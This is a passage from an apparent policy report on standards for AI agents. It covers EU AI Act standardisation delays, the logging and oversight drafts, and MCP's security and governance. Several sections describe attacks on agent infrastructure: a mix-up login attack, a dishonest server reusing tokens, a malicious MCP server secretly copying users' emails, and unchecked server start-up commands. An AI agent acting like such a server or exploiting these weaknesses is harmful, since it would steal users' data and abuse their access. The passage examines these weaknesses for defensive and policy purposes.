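In November 2025 the Commission pressed JTC 21 to deliver the "long-overdue" standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. The logging draft was due to enter enquiry on 12 February 2025 but did not do so until 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. An earlier version also covered transparency and human oversight, which now have their own drafts.

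The shortage of experts was one cause of the delays. *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* also attributes the delays to disputes over working methods, participation rules and governance. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, thinks these disputes reflect a real conflict between meeting the law's timetable and reaching broad agreement on sound standards.

CEN and CENELEC's technical boards made three changes in autumn 2025:

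- On 30 September they stopped registering new JTC 21 projects that the Commission hadn't requested. Under the pause, which ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes, new work had to wait until the committee had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards.
- In October they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.
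- They also allowed a draft with a positive enquiry vote to skip the Formal Vote.

Several committee members warned that the October measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said working groups would still see each draft before its enquiry (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)).

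The EU then postponed the law's high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that these duties start only after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, with final dates in case they never were. The amendment that passed moved the main deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws to August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

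When legal duties are delayed until a standard is ready, companies have a reason to let the drafting drag on. The seller of the ranking software gained 16 months without high-risk duties. There is no sign that anyone in JTC 21 stalled for this purpose, and the shortage of experts explains much of the delay. But a fixed date in the law reduces the incentive to stall.

The new timetable is still tight. CEN and CENELEC wanted the delayed standards ready by the end of 2026, but the catalogue entry for the logging standard lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. If the Commission then took about three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, companies would have three months to apply it before the December deadline.

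### How logging became more specific

Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". They must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), repeats those purposes almost word for word and then adds detail.

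| Question | Article 12 | Draft standard | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is an event? | No definition | A change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen | Which events matter for its system |
| How much must the logs show? | Enough for the system's purpose | Enough to check that the system matched the version sold and stayed within its intended purpose | The level of traceability |
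| How long must they last? | No period | If harm is irreversible, until someone can identify and attribute it | Whether the harm is irreversible |

The provider of an AI system is the company that supplies it, so the right-hand column shows how much the seller of the ranking software would decide for itself. Suppose the software marks down applicants who took parental leave, and a journalist discovers this two years later. The company should still have the logs if it had judged a lost job to be irreversible harm. But if it had reasoned that rejected applicants could find work elsewhere, it might have deleted the logs after six months, the minimum retention period under another article of the Act.

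The draft defines harm to include interference with fundamental rights, even when the person affected doesn't know about it. The company therefore couldn't justify leaving discrimination out of its analysis on the grounds that no applicant had been injured or had complained.

The most specific logging rules are for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must cover when the system was used, the database it searched, the input data and the people who reviewed the results, all of which lawmakers had already listed in Article 12. For other systems, lawmakers left open which events to log, and the standard's drafters left much of that choice to providers.

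The draft on human oversight seems to add more to the law. Under Article 14, people overseeing a system should be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on testing for this bias, how quickly a person must react, and what to do when nobody could step in fast enough.

Neither subject amounts to the audit trail that AUDIT's supporters want at the IETF. The logging draft defines traceability by whether a system worked as sold. If a recruiter's agent passed the shortlisting to another company's agent, logs that met this definition might show that both had worked normally without showing who had authorised the handover.

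### Why ISO's standards weren't enough

JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting more standards from ISO and IEC. The obvious candidate for quality management was ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. The Commission rejected it for Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" in what the two texts meant by risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

In ISO's general approach, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose software that ranks applicants unfairly rejects 500 people a year, and correcting it would cost €50,000. If the company sees a 2 per cent chance of a €100,000 discrimination claim, its expected loss is €2,000, so a company focused on its finances could accept the risk. Under the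 Act, it has to consider the harm to the 500 applicants, whether or not any of them sues.

The contrast is less sharp in practice because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on people. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a regulator couldn't treat a certificate as evidence that the company had protected applicants as much as the law requires.

JTC 21 also declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported. Writing separate texts probably added to the delays, and companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 now have a second management standard to consider. However, JTC 21's logging draft relies on ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, which CEN and CENELEC are also adopting.

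### Who should decide questions of rights

Critics object that private organisations are making choices that belong to elected lawmakers. The European Ombudsman raised this concern in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, noting that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. The logging draft contains such a choice, because deciding whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible involves fairness as well as engineering.

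The European Commission replied that it controls the process because it writes the request for a standard and reviews the result before citing it. It can also write its own "common specifications" if a standard proves inadequate, though in February 2026 it had no plans to. But it acknowledged that it can't interfere with a standard's technical content if the text meets the legal requirements. It could reject a logging standard that ignored discrimination, but would have less say in choosing between two versions that both arguably complied with the Act.

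#### Access to the drafting

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it found an overriding public interest in letting people read them. The Commission argues that this right begins only when it cites a standard, since drafts have no legal effect. It also argues that agendas and minutes aren't law, and that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The ombudsman pointed out in April 2026 that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extends to such documents (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

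CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code of conduct generally bars them from revealing who else was involved. An applicant harmed by the ranking software could therefore read the finished standard but might never learn who had argued for leaving the retention decision to the provider.

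The October changes weaken the Commission's best answer, which is that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. If a draft skips the Formal Vote, JTC 21 will not deal with the enquiry comments until the next version. Even if a group representing job seekers persuaded the committee that a lost job is always irreversible, companies could rely on the old wording until a revision appeared. The logging draft refers to a final draft of EN 18286, so JTC 21 may not have skipped the vote for that standard.

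#### Industry influence

The dispute over JTC 21's membership matters more once a standard has legal force. CEN and CENELEC say JTC 21 has drawn wider participation than any other European AI standards work, and Smith calls it the largest and most inclusive committee structure anyone in the field has seen. The consumer body ANEC says its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning (CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026)).

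These replies show that companies didn't write the standards alone, but not how often other participants changed the text. Published minutes would help settle that question. The critics' case is therefore strongest on access. The Commission could press for more openness, as the ombudsman asked in November, without taking over the drafting.

Replacing the committee would be harder, because the Commission needed about a dozen officials just to review the committee's drafts. A more practical solution would be for lawmakers to settle the main questions of rights in the law, as they did with logs for remote identification, and leave the technical details to engineers.

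### What changes when a law sets the agenda

At the IETF, AUDIT's supporters had to show that enough people cared about auditing agents, and IETF leaders refused their first request for a session. Nobody in JTC 21 had to show similar interest in logging, because the Commission had already asked for a standard. The clearest advantage of legal demand is that a safety proposal can reach the agenda even if few companies want it.

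The legal mandate does not appear to have sped up the work. JTC 21's logging draft reached its enquiry three years after the Commission's first request, and publication is planned for a year after that. By comparison, the IETF's median is just over three years, though that figure leaves out abandoned drafts.

Legal force may even slow the drafting, because companies have more to lose from each sentence. In 2026 JTC 21 also published EN 18274, an optional standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, at about the same time as the first standard on one of the ten requested subjects. But its subject is much narrower than risk management or logging, so the timing is only weak evidence that the legal stakes caused the delay.

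A legal mandate can also displace other safety work. If someone had asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to start a standard for tracing delegation between agents, the pause on new projects would have delayed it, however useful it was. The same person could have posted a draft at the IETF that day, and anyone could have read it for free.

An advocate in Europe therefore needs to reach lawmakers before the committee starts work. Parliament and the member states settled most of the Act's requirements before AI agents were in wide use, and adding a duty to record delegation chains would probably require an amendment. The IETF could publish a format for those records without an amendment, but a company that ignored the format would face no legal penalty.

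## Deployment before and after standardisation

The European standards for the AI Act will have legal force before many companies have used them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) spread first, without a formal standard. Anthropic released it in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to use outside tools. By February 2026 there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents), according to figures that Bucknall and colleagues cite. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

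Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (July 2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, a fourfold increase that year. Automated systems can download the same kit many times, so the kits have far fewer users than downloads.

### How MCP gained protections

MCP began mainly as a way to connect an AI application to tools on the same computer, and its first version didn't require authentication. The lack of authentication becomes dangerous when a server goes online. If a retailer put its refund tool on such a server, anyone who found the address could issue refunds.

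The maintainers have revised MCP four times since its release. They publish the change lists under the protocol's name, beginning with Model Context Protocol (2025) for the March revision.

| Revision | Main protections added |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | A framework for authorisation based on OAuth, and labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it |
| June 2025 | Access tokens tied to one server, and a page of security advice |
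| November 2025 | A simpler way for software to identify itself to a login service |
| July 2026 | A check on which login service sent a reply, and a ban on servers asking users for input unprompted |

With these protections in place, the retailer's refund agent would get access like this:

1. The agent's software asks to use the refund tool. The server refuses and points it to a login service.
2. The software identifies itself to the login service, and a manager logs in and approves the access.
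3. The software checks that the reply came from the login service it chose. This blocks a "mix-up" attack, in which a malicious service tricks the software into handing over a code from an honest one.
4. The login service issues a token that names the retailer's server.
5. The server checks that the token names it and rejects tokens issued for other servers. A dishonest calendar server therefore couldn't claim refunds with the token that the agent had sent it for calendar access.

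Most of these protections come from the IETF's work on OAuth, and MCP gave one OAuth standard, Dynamic Client Registration, its first large group of users. OAuth normally expects developers to register their software with each service in advance, but an agent's developers can't know which servers it will connect to. The March 2025 revision of MCP therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration, which lets software register itself. The IETF had published the standard in 2015, but "practically nobody" had implemented it before MCP, according to Kenton Varda, quoted in Willison (2025).

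Many developers then implemented OAuth badly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Flaws in self-registration affected 96.6 per cent of the servers.

MCP's maintainers had already begun to move away from self-registration. Since November 2025 they have preferred a method in which software gives the login service a web address where the service can read the software's details. The OAuth group adopted a draft of this method in the second half of 2025, and its slides, published by the IETF, included MCP's plan to use the method as a news item. The draft had a major implementer long before it could become an RFC. The maintainers deprecated the older method in July 2026, but under their policy developers have at least 12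 months before it is removed, so flawed versions could remain in use until at least July 2027.

### What remains optional

Authorisation remains optional under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The retailer could leave its refund tool open to everyone and still comply with the protocol. Even the strict rules, such as checking that a token names the right server, apply only to operators who choose to support authorisation.

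Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live servers on the internet, of which 40.55 per cent had no authentication, 29 per cent used a fixed token or key, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 91.8 per cent lacked OAuth, compared with about 70 per cent in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The two studies found their servers in different ways, so the difference doesn't show that security got worse.

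These figures also overstate the immediate danger, because many servers are experiments. In Padilla's study, 41.6 per cent of the servers confirmed in one round of testing had disappeared three days later. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one let anybody read more than 5,000 business records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

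Authorisation can't protect users from a malicious server. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. A check at installation would not have caught the change. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), an August census of MCP's official registry, found that 41 per cent of servers had published more than one version. The registry's developers have put off scanning servers' source code until a later release.

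#### A fix that MCP didn't adopt

In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed a weakness in how MCP's official developer kits start servers on a user's computer. The kits take a command from the application's settings and pass it to the operating system without checking it, so an attacker who could alter the settings could run any program. One proposed fix was to start only verified servers.

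Anthropic replied that MCP treats the settings as trusted and that application developers are responsible for protecting them. This is a reasonable point, since someone who can edit those settings may already control much of the computer. The fix would also have broken how every existing local server starts.

However, the maintainers were willing to break existing software in July, when they removed sessions from the protocol so that operators could spread traffic across many machines more easily. They therefore weigh compatibility against the benefits of a change, and they evidently valued easier scaling more than this fix.

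#### Accountability

MCP's security has improved more than its accountability. The July revision, described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), includes a shared way to pass a trace identifier with each tool call. An investigator could use it to follow a refund through several programs, but it wouldn't show who authorised the refund, and the revision doesn't add a delegation chain. The revision also deprecates MCP's own logging feature and directs developers to general tools such as OpenTelemetry.

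### Who decides what goes into MCP

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies as part of the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's board controls the budget and reviews new projects, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol.

Suppose an engineer wants every MCP tool call to carry a delegation chain. Under Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the proposal would go through these steps:

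1. The engineer persuades one of MCP's working groups to sponsor it. If nobody does so within 180 days, the maintainers close the proposal, though a later sponsor can revive it.
2. The engineer builds a working prototype.
3. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept it, reject it or send it back.
4. The engineer adds the final text, and someone writes tests that cover its binding requirements and recommendations.

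The last step is stricter than the IETF's process, which doesn't require tests before publication. Requiring tests would make a rule about delegation chains easier to enforce, because a developer's software would visibly pass or fail. The first step could be the hardest, because proposals outside the maintainers' current priorities face a longer queue and a higher standard for acceptance. If the maintainers were concentrating on performance, an accountability proposal could wait a long time.

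Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. The Lead Maintainers hold their positions for life, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules, which two-thirds of the Core Maintainers must approve. At the IETF, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants selects most leaders, usually for two years, and twenty eligible participants can start a process to remove a leader.

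MCP reserves no positions for companies, but Bucknall and colleagues found that all of its leaders worked for the foundation's eight top-tier members: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation's rules allow only eight members in that tier. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the foundation's charter.

Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse anyone of abusing this power, and they acknowledge that it could help security. The Lead Maintainers could probably make authorisation mandatory faster than the IETF could. But they could also block a protection that would be expensive for their employers, and other contributors could not remove them.

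#### A2A

Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents work with each other. A retailer's agent could use MCP to issue a refund and A2A to get a parcel's location from a delivery company's agent. A2A's designers expected agents from different companies to interact, so each agent publishes a description of its skills and the login methods it accepts.

A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, so one board now oversees both A2A and MCP, and eight companies hold all but one of its seats. Like MCP, A2A started at a single company and spread without a formal standard. Researchers have studied MCP's security much more than A2A's, so it is unclear whether A2A's earlier attention to separate companies has made its users safer.

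### Lessons from early internet protocols

Bucknall and colleagues published their comparison of MCP with early internet protocols in October 2026, drawing on technical documents, earlier research, and the charters and membership rules of the organisations involved. They did not measure security themselves, so their argument about MCP's future depends on how similar the two histories are.

The internet's early designers worked within a small academic community and mostly trusted its members. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. The following year Steve Bellovin published serious flaws in the internet's basic protocols. The version of the web's protocol that the IETF published in 1996 still had no built-in encryption.

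Bucknall and colleagues conclude that adding security later is hard because the secure version has to compete with an insecure one that people already use. Official support may not overcome this. In the 1980s, European governments and companies such as IBM backed OSI, a rival set of network protocols that ISO helped to develop. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI standards organised their work by email over the internet protocols they hoped to replace. An IETF protocol from the agentproto effort could face similar competition from MCP and A2A.

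MCP differs from the early web in that its maintainers published an authorisation framework four months after release, when there were far fewer servers to change. Zhou and colleagues found that two in five servers still had no authentication more than a year later, which suggests that publishing a protection early isn't enough.

### Protections that waited for users

The IETF has standardised several protections that operators then took many years to adopt. HTTPS encrypts web traffic. DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that turns a website's name into an address, so an attacker can't send visitors to a false address. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets networks check who may announce a route to a block of addresses, so one network can't easily divert another's traffic.

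| Protection | Standardised | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | Now widespread, but half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017 |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10% |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% |

The DNSSEC and RPKI figures come from Bucknall and colleagues. They measure coverage of different things, so RPKI isn't necessarily five times as successful as DNSSEC. A network's signed record of its routes only helps if other networks check it and reject false announcements.

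#### Why nobody wants to go first

Some protections benefit a company only if others use them too. Suppose 100 companies have agents that deal with each other, and each company could keep signed delegation records for $10,000 a year. The records help settle a dispute only if both companies keep them, so a company that keeps records saves $200 a year in dispute costs for each partner that also does.

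| Other companies keeping records | Yearly saving | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| 25 | $5,000 | −$5,000 |
| 50 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 99 | $19,800 | +$9,800 |

If all 100 companies took part, they would gain a total of $980,000 a year. But the first to do so would lose $10,000, so it might wait for the others indefinitely.

Free software could solve the problem by reducing the cost. If keeping records cost only $2,000, a company would break even with ten partners. A large customer could also solve it. If a payment company required 60 of the companies to keep records, each of the other 40 would save $12,000 by joining, which is more than the cost.

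Signing a website's address with DNSSEC helps only if other people's systems check the signature. HTTPS had less of this problem because browsers already supported it, so a website protected its visitors as soon as it turned on encryption. HTTPS still spread slowly because certificates cost money, setup was difficult, and websites that ignored it lost little.

Those conditions changed in the 2010s. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate service, made certificates free and easier to install. Browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes came so close together that it is hard to tell which mattered most.

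Authorisation for MCP resembles HTTPS, because the retailer protects its refund tool as soon as it demands a login. AUDIT's delegation chain is more like DNSSEC, because its usefulness depends on other companies adopting it too. If the retailer keeps perfect records but the delivery company keeps none, an investigator may still be unable to trace what happened. AUDIT is therefore likely to spread more slowly, even if it costs each company no more.

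### Which RFCs get used

Studies of RFCs offer a broader test than a few famous protocols do. McQuistin and colleagues used a set of 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 that experts had labelled by whether they achieved widespread, mostly commercial use. They then looked for features that predicted success in the 155 RFCs with full data.

RFCs were significantly more likely to succeed if they added value, replaced an older RFC, or had no established competitor. The security label had no statistically significant effect. The estimate was positive, but 155 documents are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

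Who wrote an RFC and how people discussed it also helped to predict its use. A model based on the original labels would pick a widely used RFC over one that wasn't about 65 per cent of the time. Adding information about authors, emails and the documents' history raised the figure to 82 per cent, though for the smaller set of RFCs. The features that help a draft through the IETF may therefore also affect its later use, but the study doesn't establish that they cause success.

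Huitema also estimated how widely people used the 20 RFCs in the 2018 sample:

| Level of use | RFCs |
|---|---|
| High | 3 |
| Medium | 6 |
| Some | 3 |
| A single implementation | 3 |
| Unknown | 4 |
| Not applicable | 1 |

At least 15 of the 20 documents had an implementation, but only three were in heavy use, including TLS 1.3. Judging by their subjects, six were mainly about security. All six had at least one implementation, though two had only one. Publication thus usually led to some use, including for security documents, but rarely to wide use.

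### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company can use ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, before others do. A certified software supplier can show its certificate to a hospital or bank that asks for one, even if no competitor has one. This gives the standard an advantage over DNSSEC, and over the IEEE's ethics standards, for which there is little evidence of use.

Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates, so a worldwide total depends on how many of them report their figures. A total would also be a poor measure of safety, because each certificate covers a defined part of an organisation's activities, which could be one product team or the whole company. Two certified suppliers could therefore have very different shares of their AI systems under audit.

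Certified suppliers choose their own tests and pass marks. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool should therefore check that the certificate covers the team that makes the tool, then ask for the tool's impact assessment and test results.

### What moves a protection into use

Changing a default is probably the quickest way to get people to use a protection, because it affects everyone who does nothing. Browser warnings made unencrypted websites look unsafe even to visitors who had never heard of HTTPS. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that MCP's official developer kits could similarly warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server. Such a change could reach as far as the weakness in the OX Security case, which the same kits spread to everyone who built on them.

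Changing a default works only if the people who control it want to change it and others respond. Every major browser could send the Do Not Track signal, but most websites ignored it. With MCP, a few large operators control more of the chain. If the companies behind the most popular AI applications refused to connect to unprotected servers that handle private data, those servers' operators would have to add a login or lose most of their users. Those companies also employ MCP's leaders, so they could make the change without a new standard.

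Buyers can impose requirements earlier, but those requirements may cover fewer uses. The payment card industry required HTTPS for transactions while most of the web remained unencrypted. A bank could likewise demand delegation records from every agent that makes a payment, and this might be enough to get AUDIT its first users. The requirement would do little for people whose agents handle medical records or delete files.

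Laws can apply to companies that have no such customer. The US requirement for federal websites covered only the government's own sites, but it created demand for tools and skills that other organisations could use. A government could create similar demand for agents by requiring authorisation and delegation records in the systems it buys or runs.

Incidents seem to be the least reliable cause of deployment. The Morris worm made people take security more seriously, but the web's basic protocol still lacked encryption eight years later. The OX Security disclosure led MCP's maintainers to clarify its security policy, but they did not change how servers start. An incident is more likely to bring a protection into use if a working version already exists and a large operator, buyer or regulator is ready to require it.
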